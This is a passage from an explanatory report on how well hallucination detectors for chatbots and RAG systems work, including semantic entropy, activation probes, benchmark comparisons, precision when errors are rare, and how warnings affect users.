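Long answers need still more work, because two biographies of the same person may cover different parts of that person's life without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into separate facts and had a model write questions that each fact would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times, so a biography with seven facts and two questions per fact would need 42 more answers.

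### Errors that the model repeats

Now suppose that all ten answers are wrong in the same way. There is only one group, so its probability is 1 and

SE = −1 × ln 1 = 0

Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the measure cannot be used to distinguish a repeated error from solid knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for errors that vary at random, and say that it does not help when a model has learned something false from its training data.

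In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) give an example of a consistent error and of an inconsistent one. When they asked a model three times which sport Masahito Noto plays, it answered baseball each time, but he plays football. When they asked who composed *The Mission*, it gave three different answers ("various", James Horner and the Doors), but the composer was Ennio Morricone. Sampling several answers and comparing them would catch only the second error.

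The study looked at questions that a model got wrong in all three attempts. For three of the four models, at least two of the wrong answers matched on 59% to 77% of these questions, depending on the model and question set. For the fourth, Dream, at least two matched on only 16% to 30%. These figures probably overstate how many errors sampling would miss, because two matching answers out of three is a loose standard and the study left out questions that a model sometimes got right, on which sampling works well.

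Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter standard, counting an error as consistent only if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models. On science questions, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. If this also holds for the much stronger models of 2026, sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

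Rewording the question may not help either. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes errors that a model repeats however the user phrases the question, and suggests checking answers against outside sources. In a RAG system, an error in a source document can have the same effect. If the football report contains the typing error, a model that reads it correctly will answer "Rams" every time.

### Reading a model's internal activations

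As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether an answer is wrong.

To build a probe, Tan and colleagues had a model answer questions with known answers. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each answer and trained a small neural network to tell right answers from wrong ones using those activations. Once the probe is trained, the model doesn't have to generate extra answers for it. Li and colleagues found that a similar probe, SAPLMA, took less than a millisecond per answer once they had the activations.

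A probe's training labels determine what it tests. Tan and colleagues labelled answers as right or wrong, so their probe tests factuality. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes that learn to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, so they test the model's uncertainty. The developer has to sample several answers per question only to create the training labels.

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026), by contrast, tests faithfulness by attaching a small network to a middle layer of a language model. For each token, the network estimates the probability that the token is hallucinated, so a system could stop an answer before the model has finished writing it.

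The training data was built from Wikipedia facts from after 23 May 2024, which the tested models could not have learned in training. In half of the cases, the models received documents that contained the answer, and in the other half they received only similar passages. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the unsupported tokens in their responses.

Most probes leave the language model unchanged, but Ridder and colleagues trained the model and the detector together, which also changed what the model wrote. On their test questions, the hallucination rate of a Llama 2 model fell from 57% to 13%. Part of the improvement came from the trained model refusing to answer 45% of the questions, close to the half that had no answer in the documents.

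Companies that use a model only through a paid service usually cannot read its activations. A probe also works only with the model it was built for. And when a model always makes a particular error, its activations may look much the same as when it states something it knows.

Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer and trained another probe on its activations. They combined the two scores:

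score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

Here s_M comes from the model that wrote the answer, s_V comes from a second model, and λ sets the weight of s_V. Adding a second model can help because models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

At λ = 1, the score depends entirely on the second model. A company could then use an open model to check answers from a closed one, without needing the closed model's activations.

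### Combined scores

Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) combines several signs of uncertainty into one score. According to Sardana, it uses a model's assessment of the answer, the agreement among other sampled answers, and probabilities from the model. A developer can run it with any language model and give it the same prompt the chatbot received, including the document. It needs no special training, but the extra model calls add cost and delay.

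In a RAG system, TLM mostly measures how confident a model is in the answer, given the document. So it may miss errors that the model repeats or false statements that the model copies from the document.

Alansari and Luqman recommend combining different approaches, such as a search for evidence and a trained detector. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and a company holds back an answer if either detector flags it. If the detectors' mistakes are independent, together they miss 4% of the hallucinated answers (0.2 × 0.2) but wrongly flag 19% of the sound ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both rely on the same model's confidence, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the share they miss together will be closer to 20%.

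### Access, cost and what each method tests

| Method | What it needs | Extra work per answer | What it tests | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Document and any language model | One call to a large model | Faithfulness or factuality, depending on the prompt | Errors that the judge shares |
| HHEM, MiniCheck | Document | One pass through a smaller model | Faithfulness | Errors in the document |
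| LettuceDetect | Document | About 0.02 to 0.03 seconds on a GPU | Faithfulness, token by token | Errors in the document |
| RAGAS | Document and any language model | At least two model calls | Faithfulness, statement by statement | A serious error in a long answer, if only the average counts |
| Search for each claim | Search engine or database | One search and one comparison per claim | Factuality | Errors that the sources repeat |
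| SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy | Repeated answers from the model | Often five to ten more answers, plus comparisons | The model's uncertainty | Errors that the model repeats |
| Probes | Activations and labelled examples | About a millisecond once trained | Depends on the training labels | Some errors that the model repeats |
| TLM | Any language model | Several model calls | Mainly the model's uncertainty | Errors that the model repeats |

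## How accurate the detectors are

In 2024 Ravi and colleagues reported that the larger version of Lynx correctly judged an average of 87.4% of answers across HaluBench's six sources, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o. The averages count each source equally, and the results varied a good deal from source to source. Both models are now old.

### Lynx and GPT-4o in 2024

The table gives the percentage of answers that each model judged correctly. Llama 3 is Lynx before fine-tuning.

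| | Lynx 70B | Llama 3 70B | Lynx 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88.4 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 83.1 | 87.9 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 68.9 |
| RAGTruth | 80.2 | 83.8 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| FinanceBench | 81.4 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 55.0 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 69.7 | 58.4 |
| DROP | 86.4 | 69.4 | 77.8 | 58.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
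| CovidQA | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.3 | 75.2 | 95.0 | 90.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| PubMedQA | 90.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| Overall | 87.4 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 70.4 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 78.8 | 69.0 |

In Ravi and colleagues' own table, GPT-4o was about four points more accurate than the larger Lynx on both RAGTruth and FinanceBench, and GPT-4 Turbo also beat Lynx on both. Yet they write that the larger Lynx had the highest accuracy on every task.

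Lynx's lead over GPT-4o comes from the sources it was trained on. On those four (RAGTruth, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA), Lynx averaged 88.6% and GPT-4o 86.4%. On the other two, GPT-4o led by 86.6% to 84.9%. But the paper's introduction lists FinanceBench as training data, while its methods section lists RAGTruth instead. If the introduction is right, GPT-4o still leads on the two unseen sources, by 86.1% to 84.3%.

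Fine-tuning helped on some sources. For example, it raised the larger model's accuracy on DROP by 17 points. But GPT-4o wrote the errors in both the training and test items from DROP, so Lynx may have partly learned to spot patterns typical of GPT-4o's errors.

On RAGTruth, the source with natural errors, fine-tuning did not help. The larger Lynx scored 80.2%, compared with 83.8% before fine-tuning, and the smaller one's score did not change. A program that passed every answer would have been right on 740 of the 900 items, or 82.2%. With 900 items, chance can move a score by two or three points, so Lynx may not be worse than such a program, but its accuracy gives no evidence that it was better.

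The Claude columns probably contain a copying error. Sonnet and Haiku have identical scores on DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, and two of those three scores also match GPT-4o's. Sonnet's six scores average 82.6%, but its overall figure is given as 78.8%. Haiku's average 78.1%, but its overall figure is given as 69.0%. If the overall figures are right, the true scores on those three sources average about 80% for Sonnet and 69% for Haiku.

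### How many natural errors Lynx caught

Accuracy is a poor measure when most answers are sound, because a detector can score well while missing most of the errors. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested version 1.1 of the smaller Lynx on all of HaluBench. For the RAGTruth portion, they report its accuracy and its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated answers it flagged and the share of sound answers it passed. RAGTruth has 160 hallucinated and 740 sound answers, so the two figures are enough to calculate how many of each kind the detector got right.

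| | Hallucinated answers caught (of 160) | Sound answers flagged (of 740) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing everything | 0 | 0 | – | 82.2% |
| Lynx 8B | 39 | 49 | 44% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 70 | 43% | 80.2% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 83 | 53 | 61% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 108 | 142 | 43% | 78.4% |
| o4-mini | 123 | 147 | 46% | 79.6% |

Lynx caught only 39 of the 160 natural hallucinations, a recall of 24%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, caught more than three times as many, but its accuracy was lower than Lynx's because it also raised three times as many false alarms. A hospital would presumably still prefer o4-mini.

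HHEM had the highest accuracy, but Vectara had trained it on RAGTruth's training set, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. On FinanceBench, where half the answers are hallucinated, HHEM was right 50.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

To compare detectors across all their datasets, Liu and colleagues used F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

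F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The researchers scored each model by averaging its F1 score for finding hallucinated answers and its F1 score for finding sound ones. Across seven datasets (HaluBench's six sources and a set of summaries), Lynx averaged 77.3 out of 100 and o4-mini averaged 82.6. Lynx scored higher than every other model on HaluEval, CovidQA and PubMedQA, but well below o4-mini on the other four datasets. The researchers' own detector, which has half as many parameters as Lynx, averaged 79.7.

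Lynx scored only 64.8 on DROP, where half of the answers are hallucinated. Patronus AI reports 77.8% accuracy for the same version, but a detector with that accuracy could not score so low on an evenly split set. The two tests may have used different prompts or settings. Even so, a customer who relied on the company's figure could have found Lynx less accurate than expected.

The advantage of Lynx's specialised training also soon shrank. Qwen3-4B, a general model released a year after Lynx with half the parameters, averaged 76.7 when it reasoned step by step before its verdict and 64.9 when it did not. A developer could therefore get nearly the same result as Lynx by prompting a smaller model to reason first, although this took about 1.8 times as long as running it without reasoning.

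Patronus AI reports that Lynx 2.0 averaged 82.6% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 79.2% for version 1.1 and 80.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the improvement over version 1.1 came from one dataset, SQuAD, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 98.6%. Without SQuAD, the average gain is 0.8 points. Version 2.0 also improved on long documents and on natural errors, scoring 85.7% on RAGTruth. But its accuracy on FinanceBench fell from 76.7% to 72.1%, even though Patronus AI had trained it on long financial documents.

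### Comparing scores instead of verdicts

Many detectors return a score, and their accuracy depends on where the developer sets the threshold. In the 2024 tests, Ravi and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated only if RAGAS found fewer than half of its statements supported, so an answer with one false statement out of ten would pass. This threshold may partly explain RAGAS's accuracy of 66.9%.

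AUROC avoids this problem by comparing the scores themselves. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a detector returns only PASS or FAIL, a tied pair counts as half, and the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy. In the retest on RAGTruth, that gives Lynx an AUROC of 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

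Sardana used AUROC to compare Lynx, HHEM, Prometheus 2, TLM and a prompted judge on six datasets. Four came from HaluBench (CovidQA, DROP, FinanceBench and PubMedQA). The other two were FinQA, which has difficult questions about financial reports, and ELI5, which has simple explanations of complicated subjects. TLM and the judge both used GPT-4o mini.

TLM ranked first or tied for first on every dataset. Cleanlab, which makes TLM, published the study on its own blog, so the result needs independent confirmation. TLM tied with the prompted judge on the two financial datasets and with Prometheus on PubMedQA and ELI5. On DROP, only TLM and the judge were of much use.

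Sardana left out Lynx's results on the four HaluBench datasets because he considered them part of its training data. This was a sensible precaution, but it left Lynx with results on only FinQA and ELI5, and it led on neither. The study also counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, which put Lynx and HHEM at a disadvantage because they test only whether an answer is faithful to the source text.

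Sardana left HaluBench's other two sources, HaluEval and RAGTruth, out of the comparison because he found "prevalent annotation errors" in them. He doesn't say how common the errors were, but the two sources supply nearly three quarters of HaluBench's items, and some labels in the rest are also disputed. So Lynx's 0.9-point lead over GPT-4o on HaluBench is too small to be strong evidence that Lynx is more accurate.

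### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons cover more detectors, but the rankings still depend heavily on the test items.

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 6,500 items, half of them hallucinated. Quotient Detections, made by the researchers' own company, was the most accurate, at 82.1%. MiniCheck and the smaller Lynx followed at 80.8%, while RAGAS scored 78.7% and HHEM 74.9%. RAGAS caught 95% of the hallucinated answers, but the researchers had it flag any answer with even one unsupported statement, a stricter rule than the Lynx paper used.

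Lynx did far better than Quotient's product on long summaries. On summaries of US government reports, for example, Lynx was right 94% of the time and Quotient's product 60%. Lynx was usually the weaker of the two on pairs of short statements, and it fell from third place to fifth when the researchers left out the summaries.

This result is hard to interpret because the researchers created each hallucinated summary item by pairing a document with the summary of an unrelated one. These mismatches are easy to spot, so they hardly test whether a detector can find one false sentence in an otherwise accurate summary. Quotient's product caught nearly all of them but lost accuracy by also flagging correct summaries.

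The researchers added ten passages from unrelated documents to the sound items, to imitate a search program that fetches irrelevant text. They didn't do the same for the hallucinated items because the passages might have accidentally supported a hallucinated answer. As a result, a detector could score well by passing any answer whose documents cover unrelated subjects, and a detector confused by irrelevant text would raise more false alarms than it should.

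Bergeron and colleagues tested HalluGuard on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled. The leading models had very similar balanced accuracy:

| | Parameters | Average | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 77.6% | 85.9% | 60.2% |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 77.4% | 84.0% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 77.2% | 86.1% | 60.9% |
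| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.5% | 82.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 75.9% | 84.3% | 59.6% |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 75.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, before fine-tuning | 4 billion | 73.8% | 83.7% | 57.5% |

HalluGuard's training added only 0.3 points on RAGTruth. Most of its average gain came from improvements of 11 and 9 points on two other datasets. Small detectors can evidently match much larger general models, which matters to a bank that wants to run a detector on its own computers. However, no model in the table scored above 61% on ExpertQA, where guessing would score 50%.

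Qwen3-4B has a balanced accuracy of 83.7% in these RAGTruth figures, but only 60.6% in the retest by Liu and colleagues, although it reasoned before answering in both. The two teams used different prompts, and LLM-AggreFact tests claims, while HaluBench tests whole answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a published score will hold with another prompt or another kind of answer.

Li and colleagues compared 16 methods that estimate uncertainty or read a model's internal numbers, using 17 datasets and answers from four small models. They did not include Lynx. The table shows AUROC for some of the methods. PRISM and SAPLMA are probes, and perplexity is a score based on the token probabilities of the original answer. The last row uses the model's own stated confidence.

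| | RAG, Llama 3.1 8B | RAG, Llama 3.2 3B | Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | Use of software tools, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

A probe's accuracy can vary widely depending on which model's answers it checks. PRISM's AUROC on RAG answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62 when the researchers switched from one Llama model to a smaller one. On summaries, none of the 16 methods reached 0.70 with any of the four models. The probes' higher scores also depend on training with labelled examples, for which the researchers set aside 60% of each dataset.

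Semantic entropy takes far more computation than perplexity but often did worse. The models' stated confidence was among the weakest signals, which is another reason not to rely on asking a chatbot whether it is sure, though larger models may report their confidence more accurately. GPT-4o mini labeled the whole benchmark, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in its labels.

### Planted errors and doubtful labels

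Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) examined 23 existing benchmarks in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* and found none that had all seven properties they consider desirable. They consider two of these essential. The hallucinations should be ones that models produced without being asked to hallucinate, and people should have checked the labels.

Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from three models to questions about supplied documents. They compared it with HaluEval, where a model was asked to make the errors, and with RAGTruth. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for detecting hallucinated answers.

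| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each benchmark | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

The fine-tuned model found nearly every planted error in HaluEval but only 70% of the natural ones in RAGTruth. Chen and colleagues suggest that the planted errors differ from sound answers in ways that a trained model can easily detect. A high score on HaluEval may therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector catches a chatbot's own mistakes.

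The judge's F1 fell from HaluEval to RAGTruth for a different reason. It caught 87% of the hallucinated answers in HaluEval and 86% in RAGTruth, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% and 20% of the sound ones. By these measures it did about equally well on both. But half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, compared with only about 18% of the RAGTruth ones, so false alarms made up a larger share of its flags on RAGTruth. Part of the difference in scores between planted and natural errors is therefore due to how common the errors are.

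All the detectors did worse on long documents. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.72 for documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is about two pages, so a detector that works well on a short passage may work poorly on an insurance policy.

People find these judgements difficult too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators labelled about 77% of the TRIVIA+ test cases correctly. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers collected up to six labels per sentence to reduce labelling errors.

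Using a language model for the labels is cheaper but can inflate the scores of other language models. A judge given a few worked examples had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against labels from a language model. The two models probably made many of the same mistakes, and the test counted these as agreement.

Most benchmarks also consist of single questions and answers, whereas people have conversations with chatbots. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot for Indian consumer law. HHEM caught 98% of the hallucinations and LettuceDetect 97%, but only 28% and 31% of their flags, respectively, were correct.

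Many of the false alarms were about remarks that no legal document would contain. In one conversation about an injury at a tattoo parlour, LettuceDetect flagged the chatbot's offer to draft a complaint letter and its question about whether the customer had any evidence. Such sentences are literally unsupported, but they can't mislead anyone about the law.

The researchers' own detector, also called HalluDetect, gives each suspected error a severity score from 1 to 5 and discards those below 4. With GPT-4o mini, it had a precision of 54% and a recall of 94%. The comparison somewhat favours the detector, since the annotators used its output to label the conversations. It also wrongly flagged some text. For example, it flagged an email address that the user had supplied, because the address wasn't in the legal documents.

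### Recent general models as judges

General models have improved a lot since 2024. The few published tests of recent models suggest that they are good but far from perfect judges.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested how well GPT, Grok and Gemini models judge one another's answers. The researchers put false claims in the material that the models answered from, then recorded whether the judges flagged the answers that adopted those claims.

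| Judge | Recall on GPT, Grok and Gemini answers | Precision on GPT, Grok and Gemini answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 78%, 82%, 83% | 94%, 78%, 82% |
| Grok | 78%, 80%, 86% | 90%, 80%, 86% |
| Gemini | 86%, 85%, 91% | 89%, 78%, 85% |

Even the best combination, Gemini judging Gemini, missed about one adopted error in eleven. The judges did worst on answers that gave both the true and the false claim, catching two thirds of them. Most of the apparent false alarms (176 of 209) were on answers that pointed out a conflict in the material or declined to answer. Some of these flags may have been reasonable, so the judges' real precision could be higher than the table shows.

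These results give little support to Vectara's warning about an "echo chamber". The judges' average F1 was 84.4 on answers from their own model family and 83.4 on answers from the others. However, the errors were planted. A judge may still overlook an error that it would also make itself, and this test was not designed to reveal that.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human raters on answers from a chatbot that helps students with university policies. Both scored each answer from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, meaning agreement with the retrieved text.

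| | Average human score | Average GPT-5.4 score | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 1.24 | 1.44 | 0.14 |

Kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study used a version that counts near misses as partial agreement.

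GPT-5.4 and the human raters gave almost identical average scores for groundedness, but a kappa of 0.40 means their scores for particular answers often differed. The university could use GPT-5.4's scores to judge roughly how the chatbot was doing overall, but they were much less reliable for deciding which answers to hold back. Kappa tends to be low when most answers get the same score, as they probably did here, so 0.40 may somewhat understate the agreement.

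The judge gave higher correctness ratings than the human raters did, and its ratings of individual answers barely agreed with theirs. It could rely only on the retrieved text, so it could not easily detect when that text was incomplete or irrelevant.

GPT-5.4 is older than the best models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably make better judges. But better models now write the answers too, and their remaining errors may be harder to find.

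### When hallucinations are rare

Most benchmarks contain a far higher share of hallucinated answers than a working chatbot would produce, so a detector's flags are less reliable in use than benchmark results suggest. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are hallucinated, and a detector correctly classifies 87% of the hallucinated answers and 87% of the sound ones. That figure is close to Lynx's average on HaluBench. Using the same rate for both groups keeps the example simple, but the RAGTruth results above show that a real detector's two rates can differ widely.

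| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 435 | 65 | 500 |
| Sound | 1,235 | 8,265 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,670 | 8,330 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 435 of the 500 hallucinated answers but flags 1,235 sound ones, so its precision is 435/1,670, or about 26%. Roughly three out of four flags are false alarms. In general, if a share *π* of answers is hallucinated, and the detector flags a share *r* of these and a share *f* of the sound answers,

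precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

With *r* at 87% and *f* at 13%, precision falls quickly as hallucinations become rarer:

| Share of answers hallucinated | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 6% |

If a company replaces its chatbot with one that hallucinates less and keeps the same detector, a larger share of the detector's flags will be wrong. When 5% of answers are hallucinated, a detector with the same recall must flag no more than 4.6% of the sound answers for at least half of its flags to be correct.

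The error rates from RAGTruth give a more realistic range. This table applies them to the same 10,000 answers, assuming the rates also hold for the company's chatbot.

| | Hallucinated answers caught (of 500) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx 8B | 122 | 629 | 16% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 259 | 680 | 28% |
| o4-mini | 384 | 1,887 | 17% |

A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example with 87% accuracy, a person who checks only the flagged answers reads a sixth of the answers and finds 87% of the hallucinated ones. About one flagged answer in four is hallucinated, compared with one in twenty overall. Of the 8,330 answers that pass, only 65 (0.8%) are hallucinated.

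If the company blocks flagged answers without checking them, it loses 1,235 good answers to stop 435 bad ones. Blocking is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 2.8 times as much harm as a good answer does good. A medical service may easily meet that condition, but a recipe service probably doesn't. If the company shows the flags to users instead, the benefit depends on how people respond to warnings that are usually wrong.

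A second detector could reduce the false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates, checks only the 1,670 flagged answers, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Both detectors would then flag 378 hallucinated answers and 161 sound ones. If the company acts only on these, precision rises to 70% while recall falls from 87% to 76%. Two real detectors would share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

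False alarms also distort estimates of how often a chatbot hallucinates. The detector in the example flags 16.7% of the answers, more than three times the true rate of 5%. This is a concern for public leaderboards that rely on detectors. The free version of HHEM, for instance, had an average balanced accuracy of only 67% over the four datasets in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

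A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.167 − 0.13) / (0.87 − 0.13) = 0.05

The published values of *r* and *f* may not apply to a company's own chatbot, so the company would have to measure them on a sample of answers that people have checked. At a 5% hallucination rate, a random sample of 1,000 answers contains about 50 hallucinated ones, which is enough to estimate a recall of 87% to within about nine percentage points.

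## What happens when users see a warning or a detector's verdict

A detector only labels answers, so the company that runs the chatbot has to decide what to do with the ones it flags. It has four main options:

- block the answer and show a message such as "I don't know" in its place;
- have the model write a new answer, and check that one too;
- send the answer to a person, who checks it before the user sees it;
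- show the answer with a mark, such as a warning, a highlight or a confidence score.

Blocking loses good answers whenever the detector raises a false alarm. Regenerating works best when the model was guessing, because another attempt may be right. If the model repeats the same error, each retry gives the error another chance to pass the detector. Suppose a detector misses 13% of hallucinated answers, and its misses are independent. The chance that at least one of five wrong answers passes is then 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. A real detector would tend to judge similar answers alike, which would lower this figure, but a company should still limit the number of attempts.

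Human review can take a lot of time because many flags are wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 flags on answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 (47%) were true hallucinations and 235 (39%) were the detector's errors. The rest came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines.

Showing a warning or verdict is easy, but it leaves the user to decide whether to trust the answer, and it may not protect the company from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that disclaimers do much to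 limit liability.

### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether marks improve medical decisions. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared erroneous advice with error-free advice but did not test a remedy.

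All 72 physicians had trained in using AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into the advice for three of the cases.

The control group saw only the advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, which was the same for every case, and a rating of the advice for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light.

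The rating was the average confidence of three models in the advice. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was rating advice from its own model. It also gives the rule for the colours:

| Average confidence | Light |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | Red |
| Above it, but below 100% | Orange |
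| 100% | Green |

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 55% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90%, so the light is orange. A green light requires complete confidence from all three models.

Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers against an expert rubric. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is good evidence that the cues helped, though the benefit could be anything from slight to large.

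The trial cannot show which cue helped, because everyone in the treatment group saw both. Let *B* be the effect of the benchmark figure alone, *L* the effect of the light alone, and *I* any extra effect of combining them. The trial estimates only their sum:

*B* + *L* + *I* = 7.6

The light could account for all of the gain or none of it, and the benchmark figure could even have done harm that the light outweighed. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed to split the same 72 physicians into four groups, with one shown neither cue, one shown only the benchmark figure, one shown only the light, and one shown both. If the cues don't influence each other, the estimates would have been about as precise, because each would still come from comparing 36 physicians with 36 others.

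A hospital that wants to copy the method could easily display a benchmark figure, but the figure is the same for right and wrong advice, so it can only make physicians more or less suspicious in general. Only the light could help them decide which advice to doubt, and it requires three extra model calls per case.

The trial's abstract also doesn't give separate results for right and wrong advice. Since half of the cases had each kind, the average of the two effects must be 7.6 points. Very different results would fit:

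| Change in score with right advice | Change in score with wrong advice | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15.2 | Less overreliance at no cost |
| −5 | +20.2 | Less overreliance, but more underreliance |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | More careful work on every case |

The rubric gives credit for alternative diagnoses, findings that support or oppose them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so the score is also not a count of accepted errors. A physician could gain points by listing more evidence against ChatGPT's diagnosis and still accept it.

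The light may have been more accurate than it would be in a hospital, because the errors were planted. Even an accurate score has limits. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a finding that confidence scores made users' trust better calibrated but did not make their decisions more accurate, because users could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

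### General disclaimers

A standard disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" needs no detector, but it appears with both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. For example, they report that in a randomized trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, the disclaimer did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

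Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) reported a more encouraging result in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They asked 419 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of 18 answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Six were genuine, six contained subtle errors and six contained blatant ones. In one item, the subtle version changed "white" to "pale violet hue" and the blatant one changed it to a brilliant neon green. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might be inaccurate.

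| Average rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle errors | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant errors | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but barely changed those of genuine ones, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. Perhaps the warning made people look harder for signs of error, which the planted errors had.

Even with the warning, people rated only 32% of the subtle errors and 57% of the blatant ones as inaccurate, up from 25% and 48% without it. Random ratings would have marked 40% as inaccurate. People also liked and shared false answers about as often with the warning as without it. Two thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was far more justified than it would be for a current chatbot.

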